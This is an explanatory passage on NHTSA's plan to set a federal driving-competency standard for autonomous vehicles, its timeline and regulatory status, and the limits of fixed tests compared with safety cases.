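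The United States has no federal standard for how well a driverless car must drive. NHTSA plans to create one by defining "behavioral competencies" and a test for each. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, says he wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. A three-year, $5 million consortium with an industry standards group will gather data. The federal regulatory agenda, on an Office of Management and Budget website, lists the project as not yet formally proposed and schedules a first request for public comment for October 2026. That request seems to be late, because Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), dated 19 November, doesn't mention it, though it covers the agency's autumn proposals on tyres and vehicle lighting and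 a December workshop on automated driving.

The planned standard would cover vehicles on public roads, so it would not help the maker of a pavement robot. It would also rely on tests, whereas a safety case is an argument that a reviewer has to judge. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements, and the agenda calls for tests that are objective, practicable and repeatable. Such tests are easier to enforce than an argument, but their conditions are fixed in advance, and manufacturers can tune their software to them. A car could then pass a test with a lane closed by cones but drive into a lane closed by patrol cars. The agenda also mentions metrics for tracking safety outcomes for each competency, which could show whether the tests predict performance on the road.
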